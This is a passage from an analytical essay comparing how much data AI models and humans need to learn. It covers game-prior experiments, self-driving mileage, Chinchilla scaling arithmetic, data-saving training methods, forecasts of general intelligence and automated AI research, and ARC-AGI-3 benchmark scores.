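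However, the saving is small, and similar experiments are less encouraging. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) used artificial languages made of nested brackets. Almost all of these languages helped small models learn English, but the gains were inconsistent across other natural languages.

### Earlier experience

The effect of earlier experience is easier to test, because an experimenter can change a task so that the experience no longer helps. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then disguised parts of the game while keeping the same layout and shortest route to the door. For each version, they recruited 120 people online and told them the controls but not the goal.

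| What the researchers changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder took a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures hid where players could walk and climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading looks (ice cream for spikes, for instance) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
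| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of the visual cues about objects hidden together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. With all the cues hidden, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route.

The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one to compare people with a program that had a built-in curiosity reward. People needed about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when new textures disguised everything. The program needed about 4 million either way, so disguising the game cut its requirement from about 1,300 times as many key presses as people needed to about 600 times as many.

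If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold in the small game, as it did in the large one, they would need 33,000 key presses, and the program would need about 120 times as many. This rough guess probably understates the value of experience, because many people gave up on the hardest version, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep others playing. On the other hand, the program's average includes only the runs in which it succeeded.

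Even the players of the hardest version knew that things fall down and that the left arrow moves a character left. Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with hidden cues, reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and they struggled badly to finish it even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. No experiment can take away everything an adult has learned, so the remaining gap does not measure the brain's learning method.

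The program also had a prior, because its type of network treats similar patches of an image in the same way. As a result, the program took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Priors can mislead, as they did in a game with a princess and some hidden rewards. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random earned almost four times as much as they did.

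The cues that mattered most to players were also the ones infants pick up first. Two-month-old babies already expect an object to move as a single whole, but they can't tell a step from a cliff until they are about 18 months old. An assumption that appears so early might be inherited or learned quickly, and the game results don't show which. What children have already learned would also help explain why they seem to learn words faster as they get older.

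### Learning to drive

Driving is the usual example of the gap, though the size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as experience. Patel says that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Even counting the 16 years the teenager spent developing physical intuition, he says, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

His range can be checked against the distances in the LessWrong post, which are about 200 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 10 billion for Tesla customers using the company's supervised system. The table is based on an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour and a count of 93,000 waking hours in the teenager's 16 years.

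| | Hours of driving | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

Including the earlier years shrinks the gap by a factor of almost 5,000. Patel's range fits Tesla's mileage but not Waymo's, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Both companies' figures count miles driven, and each may train on only some of them.

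The count of 93,000 hours favours the machines in this comparison, since most of those hours had nothing to do with cars. Yet they taught the teenager to judge distances, recognise a bicycle from any angle and guess what a distracted pedestrian will do. The standards also differ, because a learner has to pass a test, while a company needs a car that can drive millions of miles without a person to take over.

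Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of lessons with a company's entire data set is unfair. But he says no known algorithm could learn to drive from so little practice, even after experience comparable to a person's upbringing. The post's author attributes the difference to the size of the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, and a brain has thousands of times as many synapses. A network that small may need far more examples.

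Byrnes rejects this explanation, and it does have a weakness. The car's computer limits the size of the network Tesla can sell, but if the explanation were right, a company could still train a much larger one in a data centre and show that it learned to drive from a few hours in a simulator.

### Brain size and the Chinchilla law

Larger models do need less data to reach the same error, and a scaling law gives an estimate of how much less. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula now known as the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test their findings:

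error = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. As in Frank's formula, *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training text.

Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to *N* × *D*, so on a fixed budget a model twice as large gets half as much text. The best split, called compute-optimal, is the point at which shifting a little either way no longer reduces the error. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

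α × A / N<sup>α</sup> = β × B / D<sup>β</sup>

The term for model size is therefore β/α times the term for text, and the two together come to:

(1 + β/α) × B / D<sup>β</sup>

Now suppose the model has unlimited parameters. The term for size disappears, and the term for text can grow until it equals the old total. If D′ is the smaller amount of text that gives this error:

B / D′<sup>β</sup> = (1 + β/α) × B / D<sup>β</sup>

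D / D′ = (1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>

The computing budget and the constants A, B and E have all dropped out, so only the two exponents matter.

| Source of the constants | α | β | Data saved with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |

The second row comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published graph. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann's team confirmed this. Correcting the constants lowers the best ratio they imply from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, which matches the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla.

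Patel uses the same reasoning to get a factor of about ten, and concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". His factor applies only to models that split training compute optimally between parameters and text. Developers now train many models on much more text for their size, because smaller models are cheaper to run. These models would gain more from extra parameters. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model with unlimited parameters could match Llama 3.1 405B with one-eleventh of the text, and OLMo 2 1B, which has 4,000 training tokens per parameter, with about 1/290 of the text.

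The 65,000-to-one ratio for Llama 3.1 would therefore shrink to about 5,800 to one. A brain doesn't have unlimited parameters, but 150 trillion, one for each synapse in a common estimate, would still reduce the data needed by a factor of about nine.

All of this extrapolates the law far beyond the data it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. An 18-year-old has met about 240 million tokens, or fewer than two for every million synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five original runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter out of their main fit because those runs had such high errors. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law's predictions also get worse as they are extended to larger computing budgets. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage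 Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) calls for fits that cover a wide range of tokens-per-parameter ratios.

Extra parameters can make a model worse, which the formula also rules out. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on only 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it fitted the training text too closely. They then raised weight decay, which keeps parameters small and discourages such close fitting, to as much as 30 times the usual setting. The error then fell steadily as the models grew, with an exponent of about 1 instead of Chinchilla's 0.34.

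A brain-sized network might therefore need more or less text than the law predicts, depending on how it learns. The limit of seven to nine times holds for one training method with one set of exponents, so we can't use it to estimate how much less text a different method would need.

### Choosing, teaching and replay

People can look for information they lack and have their mistakes corrected. A model in pretraining receives text that people wrote, in an order that doesn't depend on the model's errors. This difference should help people learn from less data, but there is little evidence on how much it helps.

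In the experiments described earlier, teaching greatly reduced the data needed, both for the BabyAI programs that copied demonstrations and for Mayer Martins and colleagues' small storytelling model, which learned from a teacher model's scores. That teacher model had itself trained on trillions of tokens. A child's teachers have also had long educations, so children may need less data partly because their teachers have already done some of the learning.

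Feedback seems to matter more than carefully arranged lessons. The LessWrong post points out that children learn most things without anything like a curriculum, and that adults pick up a language faster by living among its speakers than in a classroom. Consistent with this, most curricula tried in BabyLM did poorly.

A learner can also reuse its experience. The hippocampus replays activity from earlier events, and many game-playing programs train repeatedly on stored moments. Byrnes objects to counting this as needing less data. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and similar games, trained on 40 million games against itself. He says that even if it had needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head", the 40 million would still be an important fact about it. A person who replays a memory pays less attention to the world meanwhile, so replay takes up part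 of a lifetime, whereas a program can replay as often as its developers can afford.

His objection is good if the aim is to compare how much processing each learner does, but the 100 games are the right number for comparing how much new information each needs from outside.

### Planning inside a learned model

Most game-playing programs of the 2010s learned only which actions tended to succeed. A program can instead learn to predict the results of its actions, then use those predictions to try out actions and learn from the simulated results. According to the LessWrong post, this method, called model-based reinforcement learning, accounts for the main part of the gap that a better algorithm could close.

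EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, searches through imagined sequences of moves before it acts. It also re-evaluates old experience using its latest predictions, which gives it better targets to learn from. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human benchmark and its mean was 2.43 times. By comparison, the program that Lake and colleagues discussed had practised the Atari game Frostbite for 924 hours.

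The high mean comes from a few games on which EfficientZero V2 far exceeded the human benchmark. It scored 62,000 on Asterix, where the benchmark is 8,500, but only 100 on Private Eye, where the benchmark is about 70,000. It beat the benchmark on 15 games. On nine others, including Frostbite, people outscored every deep-learning program in the comparison. Most of those nine require exploring a maze or making a long series of correct moves before any reward. These are the situations in which Dubey's players relied most on knowing what a key is for. Planning seems to have made up for much of EfficientZero V2's lack of practice but little of its lack of such knowledge.

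Dreamer 4, the Minecraft program, learned to predict the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised entirely in its own predictions, without playing the real game, and learned to obtain diamonds. Earlier programs had failed to do this from recordings alone, even with 100 times as much data. When Dreamer 4 was told which keys the players pressed in only 100 of the 2,500 hours, it still learned most of what it could about the effects of actions. People may do something similar when they watch others for years before trying a skill themselves.

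Both programs work in small, regular worlds. Waymo and Tesla already train their driving software in simulators learned from real data, but they still use far more driving than any person does. Developers of language models have mostly chosen tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can easily check an answer, so imagining the outcome would help little. Nobody has yet shown that a model can learn a broad enough picture of the world to practise social or professional skills inside it. Each real example would also take more computing power, because the program has to update its predictions and search through them.

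### Learning from a prompt

Developers can argue that the comparison is also unfair to models, because it usually sets an educated adult against an untrained network. A pretrained model can use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its documentation once, and can follow a program's conventions after seeing some of its code. In this process, called in-context learning, the model's parameters don't change, but its attention layers let the examples in the prompt alter how it processes everything that follows.

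A model may need no more examples than a person does on such tasks. The LessWrong post also cites rapid progress on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. One commenter adds that people have an advantage even on these puzzles, because they have spent a lifetime seeing shapes.

A model's ability to learn quickly within a conversation comes from pretraining on trillions of tokens, so it doesn't narrow the gap in how much data models and people need. It does show that a model can learn quickly after having learned slowly, like a person who spent years acquiring concepts before picking up "zebra" from a single example. When the conversation ends, the model loses what it learned unless someone saves it or trains the model on it.

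Patel argues that even after pretraining, models are not efficient enough at learning new skills. He writes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each kind of office work, such as turning old documents into polished Word files.

That spending is good evidence that a few examples in a prompt don't yet produce reliable professional work. It is weaker evidence of how much data a model needs, because a developer who expects to sell a skill to millions of customers has good reason to pay for more examples than the minimum.

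### Getting more from the same text

For years developers could always find more text, so they had little reason to use it sparingly. But Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3%. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how well a model can do with a fixed amount of text and as much computing power as it can use.

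The simplest way to use the extra computing power is to repeat the text. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as the same quantity of new text, but the benefit falls off quickly after that. Four passes therefore reduce the amount of text needed almost fourfold. Repeating only part of the text can do harm. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that small models used their computing power less efficiently when repeated material made up a tenth of their training tokens.

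Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens, or about 174 million words, which is what an ordinary person has met by the age of 15. Their baseline already used the best number of passes over the text and the best model size for ordinary settings. Strong weight decay and ever larger models reduced the data needed by a further factor of 2.29. Averaging the predictions of several models, each trained on the same text with a different random start and order, worked better than using one large model, possibly because each model learns different patterns. The researchers estimate a 5.17-fold saving for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The best group they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved a 3.75-fold saving.

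A single model can then replace the group. Kim and colleagues had eight models write new text, then trained one model, the same size as each of the eight, on both the new text and the original. It kept 83% of the group's advantage.

A larger figure, 17.5 times, comes from a test in which Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average, while one trained on the full 73 billion scored 39.2%. Part of this advantage reflects the comparison model's settings, which they took from earlier work. On the smaller set, processing fewer examples at a time alone raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5%.

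Adding synthetic text can reduce the amount of real text a model needs. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Training on the originals and the rewrites worked as well as training on 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised this figure to 1.64, and inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

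But Llama 3.1 8B wrote the additions, and it had trained on trillions of tokens. The team gives reasons to think that a model could eventually write them for itself. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining comes closer to that, because the model that wrote the new text had learned only from the corpus it was extending, although another model helped find related documents. According to the LessWrong post, the method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have brought.

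Changes to the network can also reduce how much text a model needs. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) tested a design that uses extra computing power on each token. The design needed 16 to 20% less text than a standard network when both went through the text once, and 41% less in a test with three passes.

| Method | Data saved | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes through the text | almost 4 times | a single pass |
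| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 2.29 times | tuned standard training |
| The same with unlimited models averaged | 5.17 times | tuned standard training |
| Rewritten documents | 1.48 times | strong weight decay |
| Megadocs with explanations | 1.80 times | strong weight decay |
| Latent feedback | 1.2 to 1.7 times | a standard network |

Multiplying the best results for repetition, averaging, megadocs and latent feedback gives a data saving of a little over 60 times. This is optimistic because the methods overlap and nobody has combined all of them, though Kim and colleagues found that the gains from synthetic text and averaging add to each other. The saving already includes the benefit of larger models, so multiplying it by Chinchilla's seven to nine would count that benefit twice. A factor of 60 would reduce Llama 3.1's ratio from 65,000 to about 1,000. It would also account for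 much of the estimated gap in grammar, except that the BabyLM models behind that estimate already repeat their text many times, so their scores include part of the saving.

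## What the comparison shows about reaching general intelligence

If developers combined the best data-saving methods tested so far and kept the full gain from each, a model would still need about 1,000 times as many words as a person. Some people conclude that general intelligence is a long way off, others that it could one day run on a home computer, and others that the difference hardly matters. They disagree partly because they mean different things by general intelligence.

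### Definitions of general intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough data. A program that plays superb Go after millions of games but would need millions more to learn chess is highly skilled, yet has little intelligence in Chollet's sense.

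The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which Chollet helped write, applies this idea to general intelligence and requires a system to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, also includes human-level data efficiency in the definition. By these standards, a system that needs 1,000 times as much data as a person isn't generally intelligent, no matter what it can do.

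Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, instead proposes a test based on results, the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs. A system that learns inefficiently could pass this test if those jobs don't require quick learning.

### Knowledge without general intelligence

One argument uses the breadth of what models know:

1. If broad knowledge were enough for general intelligence, a model that knew more than any person could do any intellectual job that a person can.
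2. Leading models have broader published knowledge than any person.
3. They can't yet do every such job.
4. Broad knowledge is therefore not enough.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the exam results support the second one. In support of the third, Patel pointed out in December 2025 that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, while AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude lower. Revenue is a crude measure because firms can be slow to adopt something that works, but Patel doubts that slow adoption explains much of the gap. He argues that firms hire skilled immigrants who become useful quickly, and that a model with human abilities would be even easier to take on because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes.

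The second premise is weaker because it covers only published knowledge. A model might fail at a job because nobody has told it how that workplace operates. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model to do it. Patel answered that it would not be worthwhile to build a training program for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for that laboratory's next small task.

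A new employee doesn't know how the laboratory prepares its slides either, but learns it from colleagues' explanations and a few corrections. Language models are therefore better described as lacking the ability to learn such things on the job than as lacking the knowledge itself.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) reports a similar result from scoring models on ten kinds of ability, drawn from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-5 scored close to full marks for general knowledge, but both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The overall scores depend on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally, so they mean less than this contrast between knowledge and memory.

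Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, has suggested that models could work with less stored knowledge. He imagines a "cognitive core" that keeps the ability to reason but looks up most facts. Li's measurements give this some support, since models of a given size have become much better at hard science questions without storing more rare facts.

However, reasoning and knowledge may be hard to separate in current models. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models can automate work in areas where they have enough background knowledge and a program can check exactly whether an answer is right. The foundation takes this as a sign that models' reasoning depends on their knowledge of a subject in a way that human reasoning does not. If so, removing the knowledge would also remove some of the reasoning, and knowledge would be necessary for these systems but not sufficient.

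### Whether an important method is missing

The data gap itself supports a different argument:

1. People learn new skills from much less data than models, even when both sides' earlier experience counts.
2. Larger models and other known methods can't make up the difference.
3. Developers therefore lack an important method.

Bouchard accepts this and puts the chance of general intelligence before the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000. One example is AlphaStar, a program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. After studying human games, it needed 60,000 years of play against itself, by Bouchard's count. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have put in only 23 years of play, about 1/2,600 as much.

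The figure for AlphaStar is uncertain. A calculation from its published training speed gives 13,300 years of play, which would reduce the ratio to about 580. The first premise also requires the comparison to allow for earlier experience, and the AlphaStar example doesn't, because AlphaStar knew nothing except StarCraft. Byrnes's driving challenge does allow for it, by giving the algorithm the equivalent of an upbringing before the driving lessons start. He knows of no algorithm that could meet the challenge.

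Patel supports the argument with a finding by Epoch AI that openly released models lag the best closed ones by only about four months. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he infers from this that data drives most progress, because a rival can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy its designers' training tricks that way. If so, models have improved mainly by learning from more material. The inference is plausible but not secure, since training tricks can also spread when researchers change jobs or publish their methods.

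The usual objection is to the second premise. Replay, planning inside a learned model, synthetic text and larger networks all reduce the amount of new data a system needs, and most of them do so by using more computation on each example. The LessWrong post on sample efficiency concludes that the remaining work is mostly combining and scaling up such methods. This is a forecast, since nobody has yet combined them all in one language model.

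The extra computation could also be very expensive, though the estimate Patel cites is a poor guide to how much computation can improve models. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that developers would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards, to get an improvement as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next. He worked from a few published charts of older models, and models have improved a great deal in 2026 without anything like a millionfold increase.

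### How far away a missing method would be

If the argument is right, an important method is missing. Bouchard infers that general intelligence is far off, because nobody knows what the method is. Byrnes also thinks that current language models will never become generally intelligent, but he guesses that a different kind of system will do so in "probably 5 to 25 years".

Byrnes bases his optimism about the method on the brain. He regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out nearly blank. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and the same design lets people learn language, farm, write software and fly to the moon. He points out that groups of people set up large companies without an outside intelligence assigning them tasks. Language models can't yet do that, so he thinks they lack a fairly simple core that researchers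 haven't discovered.

In the comments on one of Bouchard's posts, Byrnes noted that language models were an obscure research topic in 2018 and that seven years later they could pass doctoral exams in every field. He argued that a new method might develop just as fast. Bouchard answered that those seven years had not produced general intelligence. Byrnes replied that this shows only that a new method could take longer than seven years, whereas Bouchard needs to show that it almost certainly will.

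Byrnes is right about this. Not knowing what is missing is a reason to give a wide range of dates, but it can't justify odds below 1 in 1,000.

Another of Bouchard's reasons, given in late 2025, was that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field. *ARC-AGI-3* cites a counterexample from about the same time, an automated system described by the physicist Steve Hsu that found a new result in quantum physics. Bouchard's point about missing data holds up better. Because of privacy rules, hardly any recordings of psychotherapy exist, so a system that needs thousands of times as many sessions as a trainee therapist will not find them on the internet.

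Byrnes's guess about hardware is much bolder than his guess about dates. He thinks a generally intelligent system could train from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations by Epoch AI's estimate. A thousandth of that, 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, would take more than six years on a card that performed 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Byrnes expects developers to shorten the training to a few weeks by running parts of it in parallel.

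The data gap doesn't support that guess on its own. It implies that a learner can manage with little data, but it doesn't show how much computation the learner spends on each piece. Byrnes infers that from his views about what the brain computes.

### The computation in a human lifetime

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the brain's computation as one of several yardsticks for forecasting AI. Her "lifetime anchor" supposes that training a transformative AI system takes about as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up. She took 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second as a central estimate for the brain and multiplied it by a billion seconds, or about 32 years:

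10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Cotra gave this yardstick little weight compared with others that required far more computation. Developers passed it within a few years. The figures for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 below use a standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token for training.

| Model | Training operations | Compared with the lifetime anchor |
|---|---|---|
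| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.3 times |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 20 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 38 times |

A model that used a trillion parameters for each of 40 trillion tokens would exceed the anchor 240 times over.

GPT-4 was not generally intelligent by any of the definitions above, so 10<sup>24</sup> operations are not enough with the methods developers used. That refutes the simplest reading of the anchor, which is that a system becomes as capable as a person once its training matches a brain's computation. A better method might still succeed with 10<sup>24</sup> operations or fewer, which is close to what Byrnes believes.

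The estimate for the brain is also very uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith, whose work Cotra drew on, considered figures from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second plausible. At the low end, training GPT-4 took 2,000 times as much computation as a human upbringing. At the high end it took a fifth as much, which would mean developers passed the anchor later, if at all. The anchor also leaves out the computation done by evolution, which would have to be counted if much of human ability comes from the brain's starting design.

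The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much computation each learner uses per token. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a brain performs about 5.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 18 years. The person encounters about 240 million tokens in that time, which works out to 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B used 2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token in training, about a thousandth as much.

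Most of the brain's activity has nothing to do with words, so the true difference is smaller. Still, the figures fit the view that people need little data partly because they process each piece more thoroughly. The figures are harder to reconcile with Byrnes's expectation that one method will save huge amounts of both data and computation, unless the brain computes much less than Cotra assumed, as Byrnes thinks it does.

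### The argument from copies

Even if models never learn as efficiently as people, developers may not care. A person's education benefits one person, but a trained model can run as millions of copies:

1. A developer pays the cost of training only once.
2. Any number of copies can then use what the model learned.
3. Most valuable work consists of tasks common enough to train for in advance.
4. Inefficient learning is therefore no serious obstacle to automating that work.

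In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel illustrates the argument with a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who could work on only one project at a time. For a model, the expense can make sense because a developer spreads it over billions of sessions:

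cost per use = training cost / number of uses + running cost

Suppose that teaching a model to build spreadsheets costs $100 million and customers use the skill a billion times. Training then adds ten cents to each use. If teaching it one laboratory's way of preparing slides costs $100,000 and the laboratory uses that skill only 500 times, training adds $200 to each use, and showing a person how to do it would probably be cheaper.

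Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on the third premise. Patel thinks it holds for much office work, citing AI companies' rapid revenue growth as evidence. But he thinks many jobs, including software engineering, bring daily problems unlike anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

Driving shows that a company can automate a useful part of a job without efficient learning, though the unusual cases still need people. Waymo has used far more driving than any learner driver, and its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. But Bouchard objects that the company restricts its cars to selected areas, and Karpathy has pointed out that remote staff help them more than passengers might expect.

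The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel, that once he works out how to make AI do a task, the task is done for good. This supports the argument from copies when tasks recur, though someone first has to work out how to make AI do them.

Patel had earlier posed a dilemma for people who expect general intelligence soon. Companies spend heavily on teaching models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that if models will soon learn such skills on the job, the spending is pointless, and if they won't, general intelligence isn't near. But the spending could be worthwhile even if models will soon learn on the job. A company may want the revenue from these skills in the few years before that happens, and it would make sense to teach common skills once even if every copy could learn them for itself. Patel accepts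 this last point for tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

### Using AI researchers to find a better method

Developers also hope to automate AI research and have the automated researchers find a more efficient way of learning. Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

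Automated researchers could in principle find an efficient learner, since evolution produced the human brain through a very inefficient search that took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. It is unclear whether they could search well enough to do so in a reasonable time.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, argues in detail for the claim in its title. It describes a hypothetical point at which an AI company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. At that point, the systems would still learn less efficiently than people, but they would be faster, know more and exist in far greater numbers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers soon after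 automating AI R&D.

Forethought then answers the objection that a method discovered on computer tasks might fail elsewhere. A learning method often transfers even when the skills it produces do not. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero can master either game. The transformer, the network design behind language models, also works for images and sound. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use that same ability to study string theory.

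The weak point is the stage before that discovery. Models learned today's techniques from millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code, but a newly invented technique has no such material. A person can learn it from one good paper, whereas a model that learns inefficiently may need a large new collection of examples. Automated researchers might therefore be better at using existing techniques than those they invent. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow progress but not stop it.

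Data quality is another problem. Companies can currently improve it by paying experts to demonstrate their work, but no expert can demonstrate something beyond human ability. AI systems would have to construct better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Forethought thinks these obstacles together are unlikely to more than double the time the whole process takes.

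That estimate assumes automated research has already begun. Forethought is less confident about reaching that point, because training on one kind of research task may not transfer to others. It is also unsure how much the data efficiency of language-model training has improved so far. If the improvement has been small, past progress offers little reason to expect automated researchers to make a large improvement quickly.

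Even a model that learned efficiently would need examples of each job. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people per occupation could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would yield about 300 years of experience, or roughly 150 times what a human trainee gets if the job takes two years to learn. That would be enough for a model that needed 100 times as much experience as a person, but not for one that needed 1,000 times as much. Companies might refuse to share recordings of what makes them competitive, although Forethought expects most to agree if only they can use the resulting model.

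### ARC-AGI-3

Much of this debate concerns how quickly a trained model can learn something unfamiliar, which the ARC Prize Foundation tries to measure. Its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of the coloured-grid puzzles mentioned earlier. Every puzzle is different, so memorising answers doesn't help.

Practice on similar puzzles does help, though. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times. The foundation believes that leading models have had this kind of practice, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

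ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of short games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to work out how the game behaves by trying things, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The designers left out letters, keys, flowers and other symbols with a cultural meaning, so a player can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also ran a random player for up to a million steps to check that nobody could win the later levels by luck.

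The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula. On each completed level, the player earns

(human actions / player's actions)<sup>2</sup>

up to a maximum of 1.15. Level two counts twice as much as level one, level three three times as much, and so on. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and extra efficiency can't make up for them. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. A player who finishes the first four levels with twice as many actions as a person scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21 × ¼, or 12%.

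The foundation's paper and its later results pages give these scores on games that it doesn't release to the public:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's own memory features | 99.9% |

In a six-level game, a model that finished only the first level, using about three times as many actions as a person, would score 0.5%. One that finished every level with 26% more actions than a person would score 62.7%. Around the time of the release, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) took the low early scores as a sign that AI systems lacked the autonomous learning central to human intelligence. Six months later, that conclusion was no longer safe for games of this kind.

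*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, predicted that the scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. The comparison is fairer than most in one respect, because the score counts neither the lifetime of experience an adult brings to the first level nor a model's pretraining. The result is evidence against the claim that a trained model always needs far more examples than an educated person to learn something new.

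It doesn't narrow the gap in the total data each has received. It also counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason at length before each move without lowering its score. A high score may therefore come from replacing experience with computation, as predicted in the reply to Bouchard and Byrnes.

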